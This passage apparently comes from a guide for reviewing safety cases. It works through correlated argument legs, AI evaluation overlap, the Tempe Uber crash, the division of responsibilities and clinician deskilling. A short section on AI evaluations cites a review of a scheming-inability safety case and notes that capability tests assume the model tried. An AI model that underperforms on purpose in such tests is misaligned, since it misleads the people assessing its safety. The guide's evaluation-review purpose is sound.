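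Bloomfield and Littlewood work through an example in which each leg has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption. Even if its assumption is true, a leg leaves a doubt of 10% because the evidence is limited. One leg then gives a confidence of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. With two legs, let *r* be the probability that both assumptions are false. They make the cautious assumption that two sound legs give no more confidence than one, so that:

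confidence = 0.9 × (1 − *r*)

| Chance that both assumptions are false | Confidence with two legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (they are always false together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (as if independent) | 89.1% |
| 0% (they are never false together) | 90% |

If the assumptions are always false together, the second leg adds nothing.

Legs of different kinds can do better. In another of their examples, a testing leg alone gives 81% confidence and a proof alone gives 90%. Together they give 98.1% if their assumptions are independent. If the assumptions are always false together, the same formula gives 90%, no better than the proof alone.

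Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that assumptions are often independent. If engineers discover that their tests did not resemble real use, they have misunderstood how people use the system, and they may also have proved the software correct against the wrong requirements. Having many separate teams does not guarantee independence either. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study which found that, for more than a century, physicists overestimated how accurately they had measured constants such as the speed of light, even though researchers around the world were checking each other's work.

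Evidence from one leg of an argument can also invalidate the other. If a test reveals a fault of a kind that a proof had ruled out, the proof becomes worthless. Only the testing leg is left, and it takes 6,635 successful demands alongside the single failure to support the same claim that 4,603 would have supported with no failures.

### When a second leg adds little, or does harm

A shared assumption can account for most of the chance that two legs are both unsound. Suppose that each leg has a 5% chance of being unsound. If the legs are independent, both are unsound with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Now suppose that two percentage points of each leg's 5% come from one assumption that they share. If *p* is the chance that a leg is unsound and *s* is the chance that the shared assumption is false:

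P(both unsound) = *s* + (*p* − *s*)² / (1 − *s*) = 0.02 + 0.03² / 0.98 ≈ 2.1%

This is about eight times the figure for independent legs. Adding a third leg with the same shared assumption would only reduce the chance that every leg is unsound to 2.0%. Checking the shared assumption would help more. If that cut the chance that the assumption is false to 0.5%, and nothing else changed, the chance that both legs are unsound would fall to about 0.6%.

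Littlewood and Wright (2007) found in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* that adding a second leg to an argument can even reduce confidence. They modelled a testing leg and a proof leg with a Bayesian network, which links probabilities to show how learning one fact should change belief in others. In the model, doubt about the specification against which engineers prove the software correct increases doubt about the test oracle, the means of deciding whether the software passed each test. In one reasonably plausible example, a successful proof cut the doubt about the claim to a third of what testing alone had left. With other beliefs as inputs to the model, a successful proof increased the doubt.

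Suppose, with invented numbers, that software has passed all its tests but there is a 10% chance that its specification is wrong. If the specification is wrong, the test oracle is wrong too, and we cautiously treat the claim as false. If the specification is right, the tests leave a 1% doubt about the claim. The total doubt is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01, or about 11%.

Engineers then prove that the software meets the specification. Suppose the proof always succeeds when the specification is wrong, because a wrong specification is vague and easy to satisfy, but succeeds only half the time when the specification is right. After a successful proof, the chance that the specification is wrong is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45), or 18%. Even if the proof removes all other doubt, total doubt rises from 11% to 18%.

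Littlewood and Wright don't say whether this happens when experts judge real systems. But a reviewer can check for it by asking how easily the second leg could still have succeeded if the shared assumption were false.

### Tracing what the legs share

Authors rarely announce that two legs share an assumption, so a reviewer has to look for it:

1. For each leg, list the data, tools, teams, suppliers and assumptions that it depends on.
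2. Trace each item to its origin. Two datasets may come from the same archive, and two companies may use the same subcontractor.
3. Mark every item that appears under more than one leg.
4. For each marked item, work out whether a fault in it would make both legs look stronger than they are.

Suppose the invented hospital has two sources of evidence for its claim that the software fails to mark 10% of cancers: its own test on stored images and the supplier's records from other hospitals.

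| | Hospital's test | Supplier's records | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The hospital's image archive | Images from four other hospitals | No |
| Tools | The supplier's scoring program | The supplier's scoring program | Yes |
| Teams | The hospital's physicists | The supplier's engineers | No |
| Suppliers | One make of imaging machine | The same make | Yes |
| Assumptions | Women with no diagnosis after a year have no cancer | The same | Yes |

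The scoring program counts a mark as correct if it is close enough to a cancer. If the program accepts marks that are too far away, both legs of the argument will underestimate how many cancers the software misses. The hospital can check for this by asking radiologists to score a sample of the marks by hand.

The assumption about diagnosis is harder to deal with. A slow-growing cancer may go unnoticed for more than a year, and in both legs the woman would count as healthy. The software may well have missed many of these cancers, and those errors would not show up in either leg. The hospital could follow the women for longer or keep this as a doubt that affects both legs.

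The shared make of imaging machine does little harm as long as the hospital uses that make. If the hospital bought a different make, neither leg would provide much evidence about the new images.

Tracing reveals only the links that somebody thinks to list. Two teams may share a mistaken belief about how radiologists work that neither has written down. A reviewer who finds nothing in common can therefore say only that the legs have no known shared items, not that they are independent.

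### AI evaluations that share tasks or methods

Developers of AI models often support a claim with a long list of evaluations, and readers may take each one as a separate piece of evidence. The reviewer can put them through the same tracing procedure, with a few additions:

- Tasks: several tests may be variations on one task, as with most of the tests of situational awareness in Google DeepMind's case.
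- Prompts and supporting software: a badly worded prompt, or a missing tool, can make a model look incapable in every test that uses it.
- Grading: if one AI model grades all the answers, its mistakes affect all the results.
- Effort: every test of whether a model lacks an ability relies on the assumption that the model tried.

A simple formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of more tests. If the errors of *n* equally accurate tests all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is as precise as the average of this many independent tests:

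*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the tests' errors have a correlation of 0.3, ten tests provide as much information as 2.7 independent ones, and twenty provide as much as 3.0. No number of tests would provide more than about 3.3 independent ones would (1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation). Nobody knows the actual correlation, because measuring the errors would require knowing the model's true ability. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the reviewers declined to give numerical estimates of how strongly the tests supported the company's claims, partly because the evidence overlapped.

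The degree of dependence can determine whether a case gives enough confidence. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of an argument that an AI model could not significantly help cyberattackers. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. Reaching 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each component, which they expected to be very hard to achieve. They suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might help, but leave the question open.

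If each leg has a 5% chance of being unsound, and we treat a component as established whenever at least one of its legs is sound, a single leg gives 95% confidence, which is too little. Two independent legs give 99.75%, which is enough. Two legs with the shared assumption give 97.9%, which is too little.

### When dependence cannot be measured

Engineers can measure dependence between safeguards that fail often. Radiologists miss so many of the unmarked cancers that the hospital can count joint failures in its planted-error test instead of estimating a covariance. For safeguards that should fail together only once in 100 million uses, engineers would need about 300 million uses without a joint failure to be 95% confident of that rate. Bloomfield and Rushby say there is no feasible way to validate independence, though engineers can justify modest confidence in it and can detect signs that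 it is absent.

Independence is even harder to measure for arguments, because nobody can rerun a safety case thousands of times and count how often both legs turn out to be unsound. Bloomfield and Littlewood say that estimating the probabilities in their model is hugely difficult. Their examples are more useful for seeing how much confidence changes with the degree of dependence than for calculating confidence in a real system.

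A reviewer can still set an upper limit. Two things cannot both fail more often than the more reliable one fails by itself, so

P(both fail) ≤ the smaller of the two failure probabilities

For two legs with a 5% chance each, the limit is 5%, so the second leg adds no numerical credit. For the hospital, the limit is the software's miss rate of 10%. Even if radiologists missed all 8 unmarked cancers, as well as 5% of the 72 marked ones, they would miss 11.6 of the 80, compared with 16 without the software. If the 5% figure is right, the hospital could therefore claim, without knowing anything about dependence, that its radiologists miss fewer cancers with the software, but it could not claim to meet its limit of 6.

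Dependence is a danger where one safeguard or argument leg is supposed to make up for the failure of another. Where several claims must all be true, dependence is not a problem if the authors add up the probabilities that each is false, because the chance that at least one is false cannot exceed that sum, however the claims are related. A reviewer who is short of time can therefore concentrate on the places where the authors have multiplied small failure probabilities together.

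If the authors cannot measure the dependence, the reviewer should first check whether the top claim holds at the upper limit. If it does, the dependence does not need to be known. Otherwise, the reviewer can accept a figure between that limit and the result for independence, as long as the authors have traced the shared items, allowed for each one in the calculation, and recorded possible unknown links as a residual doubt. Separate teams, or a statement that the safeguards are "diverse", are not enough to justify such a figure. Without the tracing, the reviewer should calculate confidence from the stronger leg alone and treat the other as a useful check that adds nothing to the calculated figure.

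## Checking whether responsibilities match what people can do

A safeguard that depends on a person can fail even if it shares nothing with the machine, because the person may be unable to do what the case requires. For example, the breast-screening case assumes without evidence that a radiologist examines every image in full and can act on any suspicion.

Responsibilities are misaligned when a case assigns a duty to someone who lacks the authority, information, time, skill or incentive to perform it, or assigns a necessary duty to nobody. A sentence such as "the clinician remains responsible for the final decision" can hide the problem, because it could mean that the clinician has to make the decision or only that the clinician will be blamed if it goes wrong.

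### Four senses of responsibility

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four senses of "responsibility", following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The table applies them to a cancer that both the software and the radiologist missed.

| Sense | What has to be true | The missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The actor was one of the causes of the outcome | The software left the cancer unmarked, and the radiologist passed the image as normal |
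| Role | The actor's position carries a task, or a moral or legal duty | The radiologist had the task of examining the whole image |
| Legal liability | For negligence, the actor owed the victim a duty of care, breached it, and so caused harm that the duty covers | A court may order the hospital to compensate the woman |
| Moral | The actor was a cause, could have acted otherwise and could have foreseen the result. To deserve blame, the actor must also have fallen short of a duty or standard of care | Colleagues may blame a radiologist who skipped images to leave early, but should not blame one who had no time to look |

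Porter and colleagues count something as a cause of an outcome if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce it, so an outcome can have several causes. An AI system can be a cause in this sense, and it can have tasks. They argue that it cannot be liable or blameworthy, because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. Any question of liability or blame is therefore about people and organisations.

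Causing harm is not enough to make someone liable or blameworthy. Porter and colleagues mention an NHS England document that advises accident investigators to avoid the word "cause" because people associate it with blame. Porter and colleagues think investigators could keep studying causes without accusing anyone if causation were kept separate from liability and blame.

A safety case needs role responsibility above all. Liability and blame come after the harm, so they reduce missed cancers only if the prospect of being held liable or blamed changes what people do beforehand.

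Porter and colleagues also propose four tests of whether a role is fair. The role should be clearly described, suit the context, be something the person can do with the support available, and not conflict with their other duties. They give the example of an engineer whose duty to deliver a product on time conflicts with the duty to make it safe.

### Tracing duties through a system

Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, turn these ideas into a method for drawing and checking a map of responsibilities. A team lists the people, organisations and AI systems involved, the tasks each performs and the things each produces, such as data or warnings. Lines on the map show who relies on whose work. The team then uses a set of prompts to check whether each task could be missing, insufficient, incorrect, badly timed, duplicated, given to the wrong person or given to someone who already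 has too much to do.

The group tried the method on software it was developing for people with type 2 diabetes. The software predicts whether a patient has a high or low risk of a complication, such as a heart attack, within six months, and a clinician decides what to do. The analysis found problems throughout the process, from gaps in the training data to bugs in other companies' software tools.

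For five of the seven problems in the published extract, the remedies rely on the clinician to do things such as apply their expertise, talk with the patient and follow up on the patient's progress. Several remedies also rely on the software's explanations of its predictions, although according to another row of the same analysis, those explanations may add little insight. Ryan and colleagues conclude that the clinician's tasks could overload clinicians and lengthen consultations, and that the software might increase the clinician's burden of risk instead of reducing it.

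There is no evidence yet that the method prevents harm. The group analysed its own system and has validated the work mainly through expert and peer review. A reviewer can still apply the most useful part in an afternoon by listing the remedies in a hazard log and counting how many each person has to carry out.

### Five conditions for every duty

To check the duties in a case, a reviewer can mark every sentence that requires somebody to do something for the top claim to hold. Sentences without a subject need special attention. "Updates will be tested" sounds like a safeguard but does not name anyone to do the testing. For each duty, the reviewer writes down who holds it and asks about five conditions:

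- Authority: can the holder act without permission, and has anyone in that post ever done so?
- Information: what will the holder see at the moment of acting, and does it reveal the problem?
- Time: how long does the duty take under a normal workload, and how long does the holder have?
- Skill: how often do people in that post perform the duty correctly?
- Incentive: what does the organisation measure and reward, and what happens to someone who acts on a false alarm?

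Here are three rows for the breast-screening hospital, with invented answers. The second covers the handover between the software supplier and the hospital.

| Duty | Holder | Authority | Information | Time | Skill | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examine every image in full, marked or not | The radiologist | Yes: can recall any woman | Partly: sees the image, but does not know which cancers the software tends to miss | No: the reading target allows only a quick look at unmarked images | Partly: misses 40% of unmarked cancers even without the software | No: the hospital counts images read |
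| Test each software update on the hospital's own images before use | Nobody: the supplier and the hospital each expect the other to do it | Hospital only: it can delay an update | Split: the supplier knows what has changed, and the hospital has the images | Unknown: nobody has planned the work | Both have staff who could do it | No: a delay costs both of them money |
| Suspend the software if radiologists miss too many cancers | The head of screening | No: only the hospital's board can suspend it | Late: some missed cancers come to light after more than a year | Yes | Yes | No: suspension would lengthen the waiting list, on which the hospital judges this manager |

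A "no" in the table can be enough to make the case fail. Take the radiologist's lack of time. Suppose that a share *g* of the unmarked cancers are on images that radiologists have to hurry through, and that they miss 90% of those cancers. Suppose also that they miss only 20% of the other unmarked cancers, the optimistic figure in the case. Their miss rate for unmarked cancers is then:

0.20(1 − *g*) + 0.90*g* = 0.20 + 0.70*g*

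The hospital can meet its limit of 6 missed cancers only if this rate is 30% or less, so the case fails if *g* is more than one in seven.

The untested update could do similar damage. If it doubled the share of cancers that the software fails to mark, from 10% to 20%, and the case's other figures stayed the same, radiologists would miss 80 × (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05), or 6.4 cancers.

The authors can fix a failed condition by changing the work, such as lowering the reading target or giving the head of screening the power to suspend the software. They can also move the duty to someone who can perform it. The supplier might agree to announce each update a month in advance, so that the hospital's physicists have time to run it on stored images. If neither is possible, the authors should stop relying on the duty in their calculation.

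### The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

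One operator sat in the driver's seat. She had to watch the road and the driving system, keep her hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, take over in an emergency, and report unusual events, using a tablet. The last seconds went as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her but classes her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
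| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclasses her several times as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, discarding her earlier positions each time | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking | Is looking down |
| About 1 | Is still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gentle slowdown | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer left |

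Uber's engineers had designed the system to suppress braking for one second in an emergency because they were worried about false alarms. The system did not alert the operator during that second. If its maximum permitted braking could not prevent a collision, it would not brake hard to reduce the impact either. The company relied on the operator to deal with such situations.

The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the vehicle was moving on public roads. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

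Uber had made several choices that left safety depending on this one person. About five months earlier, it had removed the second operator from its test vehicles. That operator recorded unusual events and could also watch for danger. Uber's system also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system switched on. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed below 10 mph in the other three. However, Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

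The vehicles had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Uber had no dedicated safety manager and had given those duties to the head of operations, who had no experience managing safety.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross the road outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. These findings are about causes, and under its rules the agency does not assign fault or blame.

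The five conditions help to show what was wrong with the operator's main duty, to take over in an emergency:

- She had the authority, since she could brake or steer at any moment.
- She had the information if she was watching the road, where nothing blocked her view of Herzberg. The system's alarm was useless because it came too late.
- She had enough time only if she was already paying attention. At that speed the car needed about two seconds of full braking to stop, and the alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact.
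- She had the skill, as far as the records show. She had completed a three-week course and had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode.
- Her incentives were mixed. Using a phone at the wheel was a dismissible offence, but she had little reason to expect that anyone would notice. A few months before the crash, Uber had rewarded her for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which measures attention to the road.

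The duty was therefore possible at any moment but hard to sustain for a whole shift. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each vehicle, kept Volvo's braking on, and installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

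The legal consequences fell on the operator. In a March 2019 letter, the Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019) found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The office had taken over the charging decision because the local prosecutor had worked with Uber. Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and was sentenced to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family without admitting liability. Ryan and colleagues regret the settlement because a trial could have tested who is liable under civil law when such a system contributes to a death.

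### When operators absorb the blame

People in the operator's position can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to absorb the force of a crash, she argues, the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame when the whole system fails, even if that person had little control over it.

As Porter and colleagues explain, observers can easily see that an operator failed to step in, whereas engineering and management decisions are further from the accident. The operator's job is also often to be the last safeguard, so people may conclude that the operator alone failed, and the engineers and managers may escape scrutiny.

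Tempe fits this argument only in part. Vasquez had far more control than the term suggests, since she could have stopped the car, and Porter and colleagues accept that she was negligent. The distribution of consequences does support Elish, because the NTSB also found failings by Uber and the state of Arizona, but only the operator received a criminal conviction. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether we can reasonably expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. The NTSB's estimate of two to four seconds weakens that defence in this crash. The defence would be stronger in another example from Porter and colleagues, in which a car requires an immediate takeover but leaves the driver no time to make one.

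Clinicians face a related risk of becoming what researchers call a "liability sink". A clinician who follows a wrong AI recommendation may bear all the legal liability for the harm, partly because the person nearest to the patient is often the easiest to sue. This can happen even if the hospital encourages staff to defer to the software. Porter and colleagues cite a study recommending that, until product liability law changes, health services use only AI tools that present information without making direct recommendations.

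That would not solve the problem in breast screening. Software that marks suspicious areas arguably only presents information, but in the invented hospital's planted-error test it made radiologists miss more of the cancers it had not marked. A court may consider only that the radiologist missed a cancer, and not how the software contributed.

### Does naming a decision-maker help?

Defenders of human oversight can argue, with some justification, that a case should always name a human decision-maker, because otherwise everyone involved can blame someone else. So many people contribute to a complex system that it can be impossible to tell who was responsible for an outcome, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. When Ryan and colleagues mapped the Tempe crash, for example, they could attribute the poor risk analysis only to Uber as a company, because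 the public documents did not name the individuals involved. Accountability can also make people more careful, as it did in some of the experiments by Skitka and colleagues.

In the Tempe crash, the operator was clearly responsible for stopping the car, and Uber had a clear penalty for using a phone, but she still did not keep her eyes on the road. Uber had also named someone to manage safety, but that person lacked the experience to do it. Naming people made it easier to say afterwards who had failed, but it did not provide a second operator or a working brake.

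Ryan and colleagues want to clarify responsibilities in advance so that people are not left open to unfair blame and organisations can learn from mistakes. They disagree with the philosopher Lauritz Munch and others, who argue that gaps in responsibility can be good. In Munch's view, nobody takes unfair blame if nobody is clearly responsible, and handing decisions to AI relieves people of the burden of making them.

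The reply is most convincing as a reason to name more people, including those who make decisions long before an accident. In Uber's case, that would mean naming whoever decided to switch off Volvo's braking and whoever decided that one operator was enough. A reviewer can accept a name as evidence of accountability, but should check that the duty meets the five conditions before accepting the name as evidence that the person will prevent harm.

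### How the law divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight of high-risk AI systems between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, interpreting its output, overriding it and stopping it. The article also explicitly requires the provider to enable these people to remain aware of automation bias.

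Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. It must also use the system according to the provider's instructions and monitor its operation. These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported that month.

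Together, Articles 14 and 26 directly cover authority, information and skill. Neither mentions time, though it could come under the deployer's duty of support, and neither covers incentives such as reading targets. A reviewer who receives a statement of compliance with both articles should therefore still fill in the table.

England has a similar division for health software. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* says two standards are legally required, DCB0129 for developers and DCB0160 for the organisations that adopt their products. Both must assess the risks. The developer must also keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

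The current versions of both standards date from 2018, and NHS England is reviewing them. NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* announced a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026, which has now closed. The trade publication HTN reports that one question was whether other risk management standards should replace the present ones. A reviewer working in England should check which versions apply before relying on a claim of compliance.

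Even when the supplier and the hospital each assess the risks, some risks can be left for neither to manage. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers to provide safety documents good enough for the adopting organisation to make its own informed assessment. The reviewer can check for unmanaged risks by comparing the two organisations' hazard logs. Every risk that the supplier leaves to the hospital should appear in the hospital's log, with a named person who has agreed to manage it.

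If the invented hospital were in England, this comparison might reveal its missing test of software updates. The supplier might have recorded in its log that hospitals must check each update on their own images, while the hospital recorded in its log that the supplier tests all updates. Both organisations would have carried out a risk assessment, but radiologists would still be using software that nobody had tested on the hospital's images.

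## Checking whether the case allows for changes in behaviour over time

After a hospital approves a safety case, people can adapt to the system and work differently, even if nobody changes the software or their duties. The breast-screening case assumes, without evidence, that this will not happen.

A reviewer can begin by asking how long the participants in each trial had used the system, and how long the claim is meant to hold. Suppose the radiologists had used the software for two weeks when researchers measured their miss rate, and the hospital plans to use it for five years. The trial measured only new users, and the reviewer can record that limitation as an undercutting defeater. An expiry date would limit how long the hospital relies on old evidence, but behaviour may change well before then.

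People who write assurance cases may not have had much help with allowing for changes in behaviour over time. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, by Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, observes that much of the guidance on safety cases is about writing them at design time, and that current practice handles safety in operation much less well.

### How people adapt

Bloomfield and colleagues cite research suggesting that drivers trust automation more as they gain experience of it. They warn that people may generalise from a few encounters and conclude that a car can do more than it can. People may also keep habits they formed with a system after they stop using it. For example, a driver used to automatic braking may rent a car that lacks it and still wait for the car to brake.

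People can also lose skills they no longer practise. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines deskilling as a decline in existing clinical abilities that occurs because automation has reduced independent practice.

Some people take greater risks when they feel protected, which psychologists call risk compensation. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, drivers commonly respond to safety technology by driving aggressively or recklessly when they otherwise would not. Radiographers might likewise take less care over an image if they expect the software to reject a bad one.

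People who never operate the system may adapt too. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a poll by the London School of Economics and the tyre company Goodyear, which found that drivers would "bully" self-driving cars because they expect such cars to be cautious and obey the rules. A poll cannot show how often drivers will do this. But if drivers behaved normally in a trial because they did not recognise the car as automated, the trial may not represent the traffic the car will meet once drivers recognise it.

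In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), Jens Rasmussen described a more gradual change. Managers try to cut costs, and staff try to reduce their effort. Both pressures push everyday practice towards the limit of what is safe, and people may not know where that limit is until they cross it. In the invented hospital, a radiologist might spend a few seconds less on each unmarked image during a busy week. Only one examination in 1,250 contains an unmarked cancer, so nothing visibly goes wrong. The faster pace becomes normal, and managers may build it into the next reading target.

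Adaptation can also make a system safer. The radiologists who said they learn where their software tends to go wrong, and recheck those findings, are an example. A reviewer therefore cannot tell from general principles whether a hospital's miss rate will rise or fall.

### Why safety drivers become less effective

A safety driver, such as the operator in Tempe, is supposed to take over when an automated test vehicle makes a mistake. Bloomfield and colleagues give two reasons why these drivers may become less effective as the vehicle improves.

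A driver who rarely has to intervene may stop paying close attention, and one who has lost track of the traffic may intervene badly. A driver who knows that real emergencies are rare may also mistake the signs of one for a false alarm.

The other is that the remaining errors are harder to notice. Engineers can correct the mistakes that drivers catch, so the ones that stay in the system are those that drivers overlook.

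Suppose a vehicle has 100 faults, each of which appears once in every 100,000 miles. Engineers fix every fault that a driver catches.

| | Faults | Share that drivers catch | Caught and fixed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 80 | 95% | 76 | 4 |
| Subtle | 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 86% | 86 | 14 |

Over the next 100,000 miles, drivers who are just as attentive as before will catch 95% of the 4 obvious faults and half of the 10 subtle ones. That is 8.8 of the 14, or 63%, down from 86%. The vehicle is safer, because drivers now miss 5.2 faults instead of 14. But authors who applied the old miss rate of 14% to these 14 faults would expect drivers to miss only about 2. Drivers would miss more than 5.2 if they also became less attentive.

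Better screening software could have the same effect. In the earlier example, the software leaves 3.2 easy and 4.8 difficult cancers unmarked, and radiologists reading without its marks miss 40% of these 8. If an update let the software find all the easy ones, only difficult cancers would remain unmarked, and radiologists would miss 60% of them without having changed how they read. The number missed by both would still fall slightly, from 3.2 to 2.9. An assurance case should therefore not combine the error rate of a new version with a conditional miss rate measured with an old one.

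### Unaided detection in four Polish clinics

The best-known evidence that doctors may do worse without AI after getting used to it comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera. During it, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. A higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention.

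In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reviewed past records from four Polish centres. At the end of 2021, the centres had introduced AI that marks suspected growths, as part of a randomised trial. From then on, the AI switched on or off automatically according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to the AI.

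The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after the team adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms (odds ratio 0.69, 95% CI 0.53 to 0.89). The rate fell at all four centres.

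After AI was introduced, the detection rate was 25.3% in examinations with AI and 22.4% in those without it. Someone who compared only these two figures would conclude that AI raised detection, although the doctors had reached 28.4% before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why randomised trials have found a benefit from AI. Reviewers should therefore ask when unaided performance was measured. If the participants were already using the system in the rest of their work, the baseline may be too low, which would make the system's benefit look larger than it is.

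The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. The study did not measure changes in how the clinics worked, which often accompany new technology. Budzyń and colleagues also list the extra examinations as a possible source of error. They explain that the centres could see more patients from their waiting lists because Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022.

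Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way, but the cause affects the remedy. Practice without AI may restore a lost skill, while a change of habit may call for different working rules.

The study does not show that patients came to harm. The number of advanced adenomas found, the kind that matter most for cancer, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after). Doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after, too few to support any conclusion.

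In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that the result is not a reason to retreat from AI. They wrote that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need if the automation is absent, degraded or misleading. The screening hospital's case relies on those abilities. Replying to this and other letters, three members of the Polish study's team described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

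### Later studies of colonoscopy

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The team measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which does not require a laboratory to confirm the type of polyp.

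| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Less experienced doctors found significantly more with AI. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% CI 0.76 to 1.12), and the lower end corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. In these doctors, the trial therefore rules out a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate, but not a somewhat smaller one. Some of the less experienced doctors did only a few examinations in the last phase, and they may have improved anyway over the roughly two years the trial took them.

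The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear after people stop using AI. That would not reassure a hospital that plans to use its software every day.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied doctors at a hospital that had put AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years and 4,712 matched patients, adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found many adenomas before AI was introduced kept up their higher rate, and the other doctors' rate did not change significantly. The study covered a single centre, and three years is long enough for doctors to get better or worse for reasons unrelated to AI.

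*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of research on detecting bowel cancer early, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. A case therefore cannot rely on the Norwegian trial to prove that staff will keep their skills, nor can a reviewer rely on the Polish study to prove that they won't. All three studies also measured what doctors did when they knew the AI was off. The screening hospital's claim is about what radiologists do when the software is on and has marked nothing, so the hospital needs its own measurements.

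### Monitoring assumptions after approval

Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025), in *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, argue that some of a case's assumptions will become false once people use the system. They propose a process that designers or evaluators can repeat throughout a system's life. Combined with indicators and thresholds, it gives a reviewer five things to look for:

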